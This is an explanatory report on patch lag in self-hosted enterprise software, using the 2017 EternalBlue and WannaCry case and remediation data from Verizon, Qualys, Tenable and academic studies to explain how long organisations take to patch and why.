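# Patch Lag in Self-Hosted Enterprise Software When AI Speeds Up Exploitation

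## What happens between a software fix and its installation?

Customers install, run and update self-hosted software themselves, on their own premises or on rented servers. Hospitals, banks and government departments depend on it for mail, file storage, databases and remote access. With a managed service, often sold as "software as a service" (SaaS), the vendor runs and updates the software for all its customers. When someone finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, the operator of a managed service can write the fix and install it, whereas the vendor of self-hosted software can only write and release the fix, and every customer has to install it separately.

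Patch lag is the time between a fix's release and its installation on a given system. It was a problem long before AI, and in many organisations it runs to weeks or months. It has become more pressing because AI models can now turn some published fixes into working attacks within hours. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this on Firefox and Windows at the AI company Anthropic. How much this speed helps an attacker depends on what else happens between a fix's release and its installation. A Windows update from 2017 is a good example because its public record is unusually full.

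### From discovery to fix

CERT/CC, a US coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, divides the life of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation, the development of a fix, public awareness and deployment. Exploitation can begin at any point after someone discovers the flaw, including before a fix is developed or deployed.

The 2017 flaws were in the Windows SMB server, which Windows machines use to share files over a network. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice for the update that fixed them, the worst could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely by sending it specially crafted messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already had an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) code-named EternalBlue.

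Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the vendor privately and allows it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before making the details public. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, point out that this custom rests on the assumption that nobody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. Vendors use most of the time they get. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme with a 120-day limit, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. An earlier study cited in *SoK* found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

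How Microsoft learned of the SMB flaws is less clear. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that Microsoft's March 2017 acknowledgments listed many people who had reported flaws, but nobody for MS17-010. It is plausible that the NSA warned Microsoft, because a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had advertised its collection of stolen NSA tools in January, but the missing name does not prove it.

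### Publication, and what attackers learn from it

Microsoft released the fix on 14 March 2017. At about this stage, a vulnerability usually gets a public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that authorised organisations, which can include the software's vendor, assign these numbers. A single update may fix several numbered flaws. MS17-010, for example, fixed CVE-2017-0143 and others.

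Publishing a fix also gives attackers information about the flaw. The vendor has to give the new code to every customer, and an attacker can be a customer or download the update. The attacker can then look for the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix, a technique called patch diffing. With open-source software, the attacker can read the changed lines directly. With closed software such as Windows, the attacker has to compare compiled programs, which is harder because compilation removes most of the names and structure that make code readable. Even so, a good deal of information is public on the day of release. Xiao and colleagues gave their models the old and new program files, Microsoft's public debugging symbols (which match function names to addresses), a list of the changed functions, and the text of the advisory, reasoning that any attacker would have the same material.

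Comparing the patched and unpatched versions narrows the attacker's search from a very large program to a few altered functions. If only the new version checks the length of an incoming message, the attacker can infer that the old version mishandles overlong ones. The attacker then has to work out how to deliver such a message and how to turn a crash into control of the machine. That last step used to require scarce expertise. A vaguely worded advisory slows the attacker a little, but it cannot hide the change in the code.

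A managed service gives outsiders much less to compare because customers never receive the program. The vendor can also install the fix on its own servers before announcing anything. Services built on open-source components are an exception, since the fix may be public before the operator applies it.

### Zero-days and N-days

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix available when someone first exploits it. Some writers, including Xiao and colleagues, use the word for any flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. An N-day is a public vulnerability that the vendor has fixed but that remains on unpatched systems. Faster patching helps only against N-days, because a zero-day does not yet have a fix to install.

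The same flaw can be a zero-day and later an N-day. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that an espionage group was using CVE-2017-0143 by 31 March 2016, in attacks on targets in Hong Kong and Belgium. That was almost a year before the fix on 14 March 2017, so prompt patching could not have protected the targets. After the fix, the flaw was an N-day, and prompt patching made a difference. The group's tool combined it with another Windows flaw, which remained a zero-day for two more years. Symantec reported that flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft fixed it in March 2019.

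CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue to track which flaws attackers use. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on researchers' decoy machines. It does not count scanning, or demonstration code that nobody has used in an attack. An exploit that an AI model builds in a laboratory is therefore not enough to get a flaw listed, nor is an attack that nobody notices.

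### Installation, and the check for an earlier break-in

Installing the fix closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. Attackers commonly leave a backdoor, a hidden means of returning, and the 2017 tools included one called DoublePulsar. CCIRC's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Miner Distribution Campaign* (2017), an alert from Canada's cyber incident centre, warned that DoublePulsar could be used to install more malicious software. If attackers had installed the backdoor before an organisation patched in early May, they would still have had access to the updated server.

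Another stage, which organisations easily skip, is checking whether anyone broke in before the patch was installed. In a June 2026 directive, CISA (2026) made this check compulsory for US federal agencies in designated cases. Remediation, the usual term for removing the risk of a vulnerability, covers patching, disabling or disconnecting the system, but not ordinarily searching for an intruder.

### Who controls each stage

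Anyone may discover a flaw, whoever runs the software, and the vendor usually writes the fix. Control differs from installation onwards.

| Arrangement | Who installs the fix | Who can check for an earlier break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted, on the customer's premises | Customer | Customer |
| Self-hosted, on a rented cloud server | Customer; the cloud provider maintains only the hardware and the layer that divides it into virtual machines | Customer, partly from the provider's records |
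| Appliance on the customer's premises that the vendor manages | Vendor | Vendor; the customer sees mainly its network traffic |
| Managed service | Vendor | Vendor; the customer sees what the vendor chooses to share |

When a company moves its mail server from its basement to a rented server in a cloud provider's data centre, the provider takes over replacing broken disks. If the company still administers the mail software and operating system, the patch lag still depends on how quickly the company installs fixes.

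England's National Health Service had several of these arrangements when WannaCry reached it on 12 May 2017. WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's data so that attackers can demand payment, and it spread using EternalBlue. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry infected 34 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and locked them out of devices. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and which the March fix covered. NHS Digital, the service's central IT body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the fix. It could not force them to, and before the attack the health department had no formal way of knowing whether they had.

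NHS Digital also ran some national systems itself, including the staff email service, and WannaCry infected none of them. These systems may have been better patched, but they also may never have exposed the vulnerable component.

Medical scanners were harder to patch. Some had Windows XP built in, an older version for which Microsoft had stopped releasing fixes. The suppliers generally managed these machines and the trusts had no means of updating them, so patching depended on the suppliers, whose support was often poor. A trust in that position could disconnect the scanner from the network and transfer images by hand, or leave it connected and vulnerable.

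Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after the attack, called security a "shared responsibility" between technology companies and their customers. That description is accurate for self-hosted software. The division of responsibility is also one reason the lag persists, because one organisation can write the fix but another, with its own budget, can install it.

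### Three intervals and the exposure window

The vendor patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in public source code and its release to users. It exists mainly in open-source projects, where developers commit a change in public and ship it later. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap was 19 days, during which users had no release to install. Patch lag is the time from the release until the customer installs it. Xiao and colleagues use "patch gap" for both delays, which is common but confusing, because the vendor can shorten only the first delay and the customer only the second.

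Time to exploit is the time from a stated starting point to the first observed attack, but sources choose different starting points. Lbath and colleagues count from the publication of the CVE record to the flaw's listing in the KEV catalogue. The security firm Mandiant, whose figures they also quote, counts from the patch to the first observed attack. Mandiant's measure is negative when attackers exploit a flaw before its patch is released.

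These intervals together determine the exposure window, the period in which a system is unpatched and a working exploit exists. In the 2017 case the vendor patch gap was nil, because the Windows source code is not public. The fix came out on 14 March. On 14 April, the date that CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) records, the Shadow Brokers published the stolen NSA tools, and Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) confirmed that MS17-010 already dealt with EternalBlue. WannaCry followed on 12 May, day 59. For any one machine, the window then depended on the date of installation:

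| Fix installed | Patch lag | Days exposed to the public exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March (first NHS alert) | 3 days | 0 |
| 14 April (exploit published) | 31 days | 0 |
| 28 April (second NHS alert) | 45 days | 14 |
| Not installed by 12 May | at least 59 days | 28 by the time WannaCry struck |

The last column is the patch lag minus the 31 days between the fix and the public exploit, with a minimum of zero. If a working exploit had been public on the day of the fix, the machine in the third row would have been exposed for 45 days instead of 14, with the same patch lag. The table leaves out private exploits. The NSA and the group that Symantec traced could exploit the flaw long before the fix was released, and each machine remained exposed to them until its owner installed the fix.

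The 59 days are the time from Microsoft's fix to WannaCry, although CCIRC passed on reports that Adylkuzz, a program that hijacks computers to generate cryptocurrency, had already been spreading through EternalBlue. WannaCry's makers had a finished exploit, so they did not have to work backwards from the fix. The Shadow Brokers leaked that exploit 31 days after the fix, and somebody released the worm 28 days later. The 59 days therefore don't show how long patch diffing took, though Xiao and colleagues cite them as an example of the time defenders had when it was slow, specialised work.

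## How long do organisations take to patch software they run themselves?

Organisations typically take more than a month to finish patching a flaw that attackers already use, and many never finish. Published figures range from a median of 9 days to averages of eight months or more for some server products. Much of that spread arises because some studies count single machines and others count whole organisations, and several leave out systems that nobody ever patched.

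### Verizon's figures for 2025

The most widely quoted measurement comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools data from almost a hundred contributors. In 2025, organisations fully remediated 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations partly remediated another 58% and left 16% untouched.

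Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the data cover 13,000 organisations from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. That surge therefore cannot explain the fall from 38% to 26%.

A longer list of flaws probably can. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, against 11 the year before, according to CISO Platform, a site for security executives. Now, 38% of 11 is 4.2, and 26% of 16 is also 4.2. A typical organisation seems to have finished about four flaws in each year while the list grew by five. (This multiplies a median by an overall rate, so it is only a rough check.)

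If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws by the end of the year, the 43-day median must cover only the flaws they fixed, because a 43-day median over all the flaws would mean that they had fixed half of them by day 43. On that reading, organisations had fully fixed about 13% of all the flaws by day 43. The same calculation for the previous year gives 19% by day 32. Verizon's wording, as Help Net Security quotes it, suggests that Verizon counts from the day a scanner detects the flaw, which may be some time after the vendor released the fix.

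"Fully remediated" is a strict test, because an organisation that patches 99 of its 100 affected servers has only partly remediated the flaw. This makes some sense, since an attacker may need only one server, but the test gives little indication of how many servers are still vulnerable.

Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, supplied more than a billion remediation records for Verizon's analysis, but it counts them by instance, meaning one flaw on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reports that customers closed 91.1% of instances from the same twelve months in which Verizon's organisations fully remediated 26% of flaws. Both figures can be right, because a high rate per machine can easily become a low rate per organisation. If each affected machine had a 91.1% chance of getting its patch, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 or 15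 affected machines would patch all of them only about 26% of the time. Real machines are not independent, because administrators patch them in batches, and the two samples differ.

### Reading a survival curve

A patch survival curve shows the share of a group of vulnerable machines that remains unpatched over time. Medical researchers use the same kind of curve to track patient survival. The curve improves on an average closure time because it includes the machines that nobody patches.

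Qualys drew such curves from 1.01 billion records, measuring time from the day CISA added each flaw to the KEV catalogue. Each column below covers a year from November to October and gives the share of instances still open.

| Days since KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
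| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The first column is a poor baseline because CISA had only just launched the catalogue and organisations were new to it. Patching got faster at every milestone from 2022–23 to 2023–24, then slowed the following year to about its 2022–23 pace.

The median for 2024–25, the day on which the curve crosses 50%, is around day 18. Qualys' own median, which covers only the instances that customers eventually closed, is 13 days from the KEV listing, or 9 days from the first detection on the customer's network. Leaving out unpatched machines biases Qualys' median only modestly, since about 9% of instances stayed open. It biases Verizon's per-organisation figures much more, because organisations never fully fixed 74% of the flaws.

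The area under the curve equals the average time that an instance stays open. Drawing straight lines between the 2024–25 points gives about 70 days within the first year, which is a little too high because the real curve sags below those lines. More than 50 of the 70 days fall after day 28, so about three-quarters of the exposure comes after the first month, on the third of instances that were still open by then. Patching the quickest machines a few days sooner would hardly change the total.

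None of these measurements starts when the vendor releases the fix, so none gives the exact patch lag. CISA started the catalogue in late 2021, more than four years after Microsoft fixed the flaws behind WannaCry, so a curve that began when those flaws were listed would miss those years. When attackers use a zero-day, however, CISA may list it before a patch exists, and the curve then includes days when nobody could have patched.

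### The long tail

Some machines stay unpatched for months or years, forming the long, flat tail of the survival curve. In 2024–25, the share still unpatched fell only from 9.7% at day 280 to 9.0% at day 364. Qualys calls the roughly 47 million remaining instances "structural residue" that customers will not fix through their normal work.

That conclusion may be too strong. Qualys published its analysis in May 2026, so it had less than 364 days of data on any flaw that CISA listed in September 2025. Qualys acknowledges that it observed late listings for less time and expects this to make the tail look slightly better than it is, but its counts suggest that the tail looks worse than it is. For 2024–25, 47.3 million instances were open at day 364 and 47.1 million were open when observation ended. For the previous year, the counts were 15.1 million and 10.7 million, so customers later closed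 29% of the instances still open after a year.

The near match in the latest year makes sense if Qualys counted every unclosed instance as open at day 364, however briefly it had tracked that instance. In that case, the end of the curve is too high and too flat, and some of the 9% will disappear as customers catch up. This problem affects the shares at days 7 and 28 much less, so the rise at day 28 from 27% to 35% is better evidence that patching got worse than the worsening at the end of the curve.

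Older flaws also went unpatched on some machines for months. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) collects measurements of two flaws in OpenSSL, the software that many servers use to encrypt their connections. Heartbleed, which let an attacker read passwords and keys from a server's memory, initially affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular on the web. Two days after disclosure, 11% were vulnerable, and after 60 days 3% still were. An earlier flaw, in the version of OpenSSL that Debian Linux shipped, was fixed much more slowly. Of the computers that were vulnerable four days after disclosure, 30% were still vulnerable about six months later.

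### Is there a speed limit?

Writing for Qualys, Abbasi (2026) argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the curve worsened in 2024–25 because customers had far more to do, even though they worked as fast as before. The median closure time stayed at 9 days while the number of instances rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year. Customers patched 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than a year earlier, but the share they patched that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

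This fits the rough calculation from Verizon's figures, in which organisations finished fixing about four flaws a year however long the list was. But the growth in instances is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it came from Qualys' broader coverage of organisations over the four years. The totals therefore do not simply track each security team's workload. The median for closed cases can also hold steady while difficult cases accumulate, because it excludes cases that are still open.

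runZero (2026), another security company, quotes Verizon's suggestion that the data may be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for remediation, meaning a limit on how fast organisations can fix vulnerabilities. Verizon's reason is that organisations at their best fix 30–40% of KEV instances in the week after detection. The share still open after that week stayed between 58% and 64% in all four years, which is consistent with such a limit.

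But administrators can move much faster when a single flaw is widely known. The owners of popular websites fixed Heartbleed on more than half of the affected sites within two days. The first-week figure covers many flaws, most of which don't get that kind of attention. Qualys, which sells automated remediation, concludes from the apparent limit that organisations need it.

### Servers take longer than laptops

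Qualys' curves mix servers with laptops and desktops, and they are therefore a poor guide to self-hosted software. In Qualys' analysis of 52 exploited flaws, the median closure time for flaws on users' own machines was consistently under 14 days. Some of those flaws accounted for more than 12 million instances each, so they weigh heavily in any total. Server software and network equipment took months:

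| Product | What it does | Median days to close | Average days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | Builds and tests software | 63 | 146 |
| F5 BIG-IP | Directs traffic to servers | 82 | 188 |
| Veeam | Makes backups | 116 | 196 |
| Oracle WebLogic | Runs business applications | 125 | 242 |
| Cisco IOS XE | Operates network equipment | 232 | 263 |

Each row covers one flaw, and patch times can differ between flaws in the same product. A second F5 flaw, for example, had a median of 231 days. Qualys chose the 52 flaws because it knew when attackers had first exploited them, and it warns that they may lean towards well-known cases. Organisations presumably patch well-known flaws faster, so the selection probably does not overstate patch times.

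The averages exceed the medians because some closures took far longer than the rest. The most extreme case Qualys charted is Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework used in many Java applications, with a median of 49 days and an average of 266. Even these figures are too low if they leave out servers that nobody ever patched, as closure times usually do.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorted KEV flaws by type of product and compared the share of affected systems that remained unremediated. Development tools had the highest share, followed by virtualisation software (which runs several virtual machines on one computer) and remote management tools. Nearly every category was above 50%. That seems hard to reconcile with the 9% in Qualys' tail. A likely explanation is that Tenable averaged within categories, so a specialised server product counted as much as a Windows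 component found on every office computer.

### Firewalls, VPN gateways and other edge devices

Edge devices, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways that staff use to connect from home, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Attackers can reach them directly, which gives administrators a reason to patch them first.

Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) examined flaws in edge devices. Organisations fully remediated about 54% of them over the year, taking a median of 32 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*. The median seems to cover only the flaws that were fully remediated. If so, organisations had fully remediated about 27% of all the flaws by day 32.

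The 54% is still well above the 38% for KEV flaws in general in the same edition. Administrators may have treated edge devices as more urgent. Having fewer of them to patch may also have helped, since a company with two firewalls and 5,000 laptops will find it much easier to finish the firewalls.

Tenable (2025) contributed data to that edition and published average remediation times for the 17 flaws involved, broken down by industry:

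| Product | Average in the fastest industry | Average in the slowest industry |
|---|---|---|
| SonicWall firewalls | 6 days | 52 days |
| Juniper switches and firewalls | 80 days | over 420 days |
| Citrix NetScaler gateways | 160 days | not stated |
| Fortinet FortiOS firewalls | 172 days | over 260 days |
| Ivanti gateways (first two flaws) | over 260 days | just under 300 days |

These averages look far worse than a 32-day median, largely because a few very late installations can raise an average by months without changing the median. Products still differ widely. For a Palo Alto Networks firewall flaw, most industries took more than 100 days, but banks, financial firms and insurers averaged 45. Government bodies averaged 116 days to deal with a Cisco firewall flaw and were still among the three fastest sectors.

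The vendor explains little of the variation in patch times. Even the slowest industries took only about a week on average to fix a flaw in FortiManager, which administrators use to control many Fortinet firewalls from one place, while fixing the firewalls themselves took 172 days or more. Part of this gap is due to the age of the FortiManager flaw. Fortinet disclosed it in October 2024, so Tenable's data from April 2025 could not include closure times much above six months, though that limit is still far above a week. Patch times also varied within a single product line, Ivanti's gateways, where the fastest industry needed more than 260 days for the first pair of flaws and nine days for another that Ivanti announced a few weeks later.

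### Counting unpatched servers from outside

Qualys and Tenable measure patching on the networks of customers who pay for scanning. Another method is to probe the whole internet and count the servers that still look vulnerable. This includes organisations with no security team, but misses servers that are reachable only from inside a company's network.

Kopriva (2025) wrote *How quickly do we patch?* for the SANS Internet Storm Center during the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, using 30 months of data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan could recognise only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws then in the KEV catalogue. Kopriva dropped those with fewer than 50 vulnerable addresses and charted the rest day by day. For most flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell in a roughly straight line and slowly levelled out, without the steep early drop seen in Qualys'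 curves.

Several things could explain that difference. Some of the flaws dated from 2019 to 2022, so their charts began well after the first rush to patch. Shodan also classifies a server as vulnerable based on what it reveals about itself, typically a version number, without testing for the flaw. Linux distributors often backport fixes, which means they repair an old version without changing its main version number, so a patched server can still look vulnerable for years.

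Patching did not cause the sharp drops that Kopriva found. The number of mail servers exposed to three Microsoft Exchange flaws from 2021 fell steeply in late April and early May 2023, after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013 on 11 April. The owners were almost certainly retiring old servers.

*Ollama in the Wild* (September 2026) studied Ollama, a program for running AI language models on one's own machine. For each of five flaws, it tracked the addresses that were running a vulnerable version at the start, to distinguish those that upgraded from those that disappeared from the scans. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the flaw, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Meanwhile, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses had appeared with versions that were already out of date.

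Anyone who followed only the original group would have seen the number of vulnerable addresses fall by a third or more, and could easily have mistaken this drop for patching. Some owners of the addresses that disappeared may have put the server behind a firewall, which does count as remediation. Others may have switched it off or received a new address from their internet provider. As the newly appeared addresses show, the vulnerable population also grows, because people install old copies of software long after the fix came out.

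For the best-known business products, scanners mostly publish snapshots. BornCity's *Over 28,000 unpatched hybrid Exchange instances (CVE-2025-53786) still online* (2025) reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet daily, found more than 28,000 addresses with an Exchange flaw on 7 August 2025, including 7,300 in the United States and 6,500 in Germany. The following week, SC Media's *Thousands of Exchange Servers unpatched in light of high-severity flaw* gave Shadowserver's count as more than 29,000. Scan totals vary with how many servers answer and how the scanner recognises them. This probably explains the increase, and it means that a change of a few per cent does not show whether more servers have been patched.

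A SharePoint flaw from April 2026 gives a rough estimate of patching speed. About a week after Microsoft released the fix, administrators had patched fewer than 200 internet-facing servers and more than 1,300 were still vulnerable, according to SC Media's *Actively exploited SharePoint spoofing bug continues to threaten over 1,300 instances*, which used Shadowserver's data. At most 13% were therefore patched in the first week, although attackers were already using the flaw. Qualys' customers had fixed 32% of instances of KEV-listed flaws a week after listing in 2024–25, but that figure includes laptops and machines patched before the listing.

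Internet scans cannot always show how many servers are vulnerable. During the SharePoint attacks of 2025, the internet-scanning company Censys (2025) counted 9,762 on-premises SharePoint servers. It could see which version each server was running but not whether the administrator had installed the security update.

### Earlier studies of company networks

*Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019), then the largest study of its kind, followed 28,000 enterprises from 2015 to 2017. For 12 common desktop programs, it used logs from 23 million Windows machines running Symantec security products. For 112 server programs, it matched internet scans of the enterprises' addresses against lists of vulnerable versions.

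Servers were patched more slowly than desktop programs. A server program stayed vulnerable for 7.5 months on average, and it took more than nine months to patch 90% of the affected servers, compared with a little over six months to reach 90% for the desktop programs. The server figures are based on version numbers, so backported fixes may have inflated them, as they may have inflated Kopriva's.

All of these enterprises had bought security products and agreed to share data. Kotzias and colleagues expected organisations without such products to do worse, which would make their results optimistic. They also noted that some enterprises may have refused to share data because they were careful about security. The same doubts apply to data from Qualys and Tenable customers.

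Industry averages are a poor guide to how quickly any one company patches. *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks*, a set of Cyberwatching.eu slides about desktop programs, reports that the industries shown took 52 to 68 days to patch half of their machines. Among enterprises with more than 1,000 machines, the best patched 90% in under 10 days and the worst took 500. Most of the ten best were in finance and insurance, but the single best was a hotel, restaurant or leisure company and the worst was in capital markets.

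In *Find My Sloths*, Setayeshfar, Rhee and colleagues looked much more closely at a single technology company with 248 full-time employees. For three years from February 2017, they recorded every change to a program file on 774 Windows and Linux computers, including servers. Update delays ranged from less than ten minutes to several years. The true delays were probably longer, because the researchers often could not tell when a vendor had released an update and instead counted from the day it first appeared anywhere in the company. If every computer installed an update exactly a month after its release, this method would record no delay.

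The researchers also counted 55 downgrades across five common products, in which a computer returned to an older version, perhaps sometimes because the new one lacked a feature or broke something else. On average, the older version had 19.7 publicly known vulnerabilities at the time. A survival curve that drops a machine from the count on the day of its first patch will miss these downgrades, so the machine will be recorded as fixed when it is vulnerable again.

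## Why do organisations patch slowly?

Installing a fix on a server usually takes minutes or hours. Most of the lag comes from learning of the fix, finding the affected servers, judging the urgency, testing, getting approval, waiting for a maintenance window and checking the result. Researchers have rarely timed these steps separately. The most detailed timings come from one Australian health agency, and a survey of 220 system administrators gives some idea of how typical that agency is.

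### Late patches at a health agency

For the University of Adelaide doctoral thesis *Understanding Socio-Technical Aspects of Software Security Patch Management*, Munasinghe (2023) studied the agency that runs IT systems for one Australian state's public health service. The agency had outsourced patching for 1,500 servers. Its staff met the contractor's engineers every two weeks and recorded patching tasks in shared spreadsheets. Munasinghe analysed the records from October 2016 to May 2021 and observed 66 of the meetings.

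Of 232 closed tasks, 132 were late by the agency's own timetable and 57 were not. Munasinghe excluded the other 43 for reasons such as duplication or missing dates, so about 70% of the usable tasks were late. The share of late patches may have been lower, because a task could be anything from one failed server to a change in the monthly schedule, and installations that went smoothly may never have been recorded in the spreadsheets.

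| Step | Agency's time limit | Share of late tasks | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the fix and obtaining it | 2 days after release | 5% | 2.5 months |
| Finding affected servers and judging urgency | 1 week after release | 11% | 3.6 months |
| Testing | 2 weeks after release | 15% | 3.6 months |
| Deployment, including scheduling | 4 weeks after release | 54% | 2.9 months |
| Checking afterwards | Next monthly cycle | 15% | 1.8 months |

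Even a team that met every time limit could take four weeks to install an ordinary fix. If other organisations have similar timetables, much of the lag in industry figures is delay that policy allows. However, the agency aimed to patch critical flaws within 48 hours.

Most late tasks had more than one cause. Munasinghe counted 417 occurrences of nine causes:

| Cause | Share of occurrences | Example |
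|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 24.9% | A team waits for another's approval |
| Late information or other input | 16.8% | A scan report arrives late |
| Complexity of patches | 13.7% | Another program needs updating first |
| Work that people must do by hand | 13.4% | An engineer investigates an unknown error |
| Shortage of staff, equipment or time | 9.6% | The engineer assigned to the task is on leave |
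| Management approval and schedule changes | 7.4% | The agency bans changes over the new year |
| Limits on downtime | 6.0% | A hospital cannot allow a reboot |
| Limitations of tools | 4.6% | A scanner misses a flaw |
| Poor planning or execution | 3.6% | Nobody reboots the server, so the patch has no effect |

These are counts, with no allowance for time. A missed email counts as much as an old system whose replacement took months.

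### Finding the servers and judging urgency

Administrators usually learn about a large vendor's fixes quickly. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) reports a survey of 220 administrators, conducted in August and September 2021, in which 75% said they usually or always expected a patch because the vendor released patches on a regular schedule. Microsoft, for example, publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month.

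An organisation needs an accurate inventory to find the affected servers, and the health agency didn't have one. Its teams kept no shared online record of servers and installed versions, so they had to wait for one another to supply the details. The agency's security adviser told Munasinghe that there were 15 or 16 versions of Windows 10 alone to check before patching.

The adviser also reassessed each flaw's published risk rating for the agency's own systems, which seems unusual. In the survey, 68% of administrators said they never or only sometimes carried out a formal risk assessment, and about half usually followed a patching policy. Skipping the assessment saves time on each patch but makes it harder to tell which patches need the 48-hour route.

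### Testing

Guidance for administrators routinely recommends testing patches before installing them. Only 36% of the administrators in *Not as easy as just update* used a dedicated test environment, though earlier research had given the impression that these were common. The share was 46% among those who answered about servers and 27% among those who answered about laptops and desktops. About half used staged deployment, patching a few machines first and watching for trouble before continuing. Some used both methods, and 12% did no testing.

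An organisation that keeps an accurate copy of a working system has a second system to maintain, which helps explain why so few do. The true share may be even lower, because the researchers recruited respondents through online forums and a patching mailing list, whose members are probably more interested in patching than most. Respondents also reported their own practices, and the survey did not measure how long those practices took.

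Teams without a test environment do not necessarily patch faster. An engineer at the health agency's contractor said such teams sometimes ended up testing on live systems, where failures caused further delays.

### Approval and the maintenance window

Approvals were the most common specific obstacle at the agency. Waits for other teams, senior management and hospitals together accounted for 69 of the 417 occurrences, or about a sixth. The change manager was supposed to approve each patch a month before installation. Once, the contractor was ready to install and learned that morning that the approval had not come through. Another time, an engineer asked to move a server's patching slot because it clashed with a backup, and five weeks later the hospital side had still not replied.

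In the survey, by contrast, 81% of administrators said they or their own team made the final decision, and only 18% mentioned a manager or executive. Long approval chains may therefore be a feature of large, outsourced operations like the agency's. But 72% of administrators usually or always agreed a time with the affected users, so even a team that makes its own decisions often has to wait for other people.

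Once a patch is approved, staff must wait for a maintenance window, a period set aside for work that may interrupt a service. The agency's windows usually lasted four hours, which was too short for some patches that needed several reboots. One year the agency also planned a ban on changes from 14 December to 12 January. Missing a window can delay a patch by a whole cycle. When a patch failed one February night, the next run was not due until late March.

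An average patch time can hide these waits. If half of an organisation's fixes take two days and the other half take 58, the average is 30 days, which describes neither group. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (Omelchenko, 2026) recommends reporting emergency and routine patches separately for this reason. It also models organisations with the same 30-day average but different release calendars. Installing fixes every two months used up 17.4% of an organisation's "capacity", roughly the pressure it can withstand before attackers adapt faster than its defences. Monthly releases used up 5.2% and fortnightly ones 1.3%. The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages mainly show that long gaps between releases do harm that the average hides.

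### Installing and checking

Installation is the most automated step. In *Not as easy as just update*, 60% of administrators described it as mostly automated and 16% as fully automated. It can still take longer than planned. By 11:20 one morning in May 2017, the health agency's contractor had completed only 72.9% of its scheduled installations, and it needed two more windows.

Of the surveyed administrators, 80% checked patches by watching for reports from users. Users will notice if the printers stop working, as happened at the agency after one installation, but it takes a new scan to tell whether the patch closed the flaw. The agency also used scans, and it sometimes kept a task open for weeks after a successful repair to watch for side effects. Some of the 1.8-month average delay in the checking step therefore came after the flaw was fixed.

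### What is particular to enterprise products

Organisations often adapt business software to their own needs. In the survey, 36% of administrators looked after programs written in-house. A plug-in written for one version of a product may stop working when a fix changes the code it relies on. Its supplier or the customer's developers then have to update the plug-in. One supplier to the health agency always released its patches a month late.

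Many of these products also keep their data in a separate database. A new version may require upgrading a database program that other applications share, or it may change how the data is organised. In Microsoft's SharePoint, for example, administrators have to upgrade the databases after installing the update files. If something then goes wrong, removing the update may not be enough, and administrators may have to restore the database from a backup and lose whatever users have entered since. About a third of the administrators who answered questions about servers did not regularly make a backup before patching.

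Unsupported versions are another obstacle, and 28% of the administrators managed some. Vendors usually write fixes only for recent versions, so a customer on an old one must do a full upgrade to get them. The agency still ran critical services on Windows Server 2008. It bought extended support for some of its old systems, but Munasinghe found that some patches still rolled back after installation. An expired licence or support contract can also delay patching, since many vendors supply updates only to paying customers. The software often keeps working, so the lapse may go unnoticed until someone needs an urgent fix and has to find the money first.

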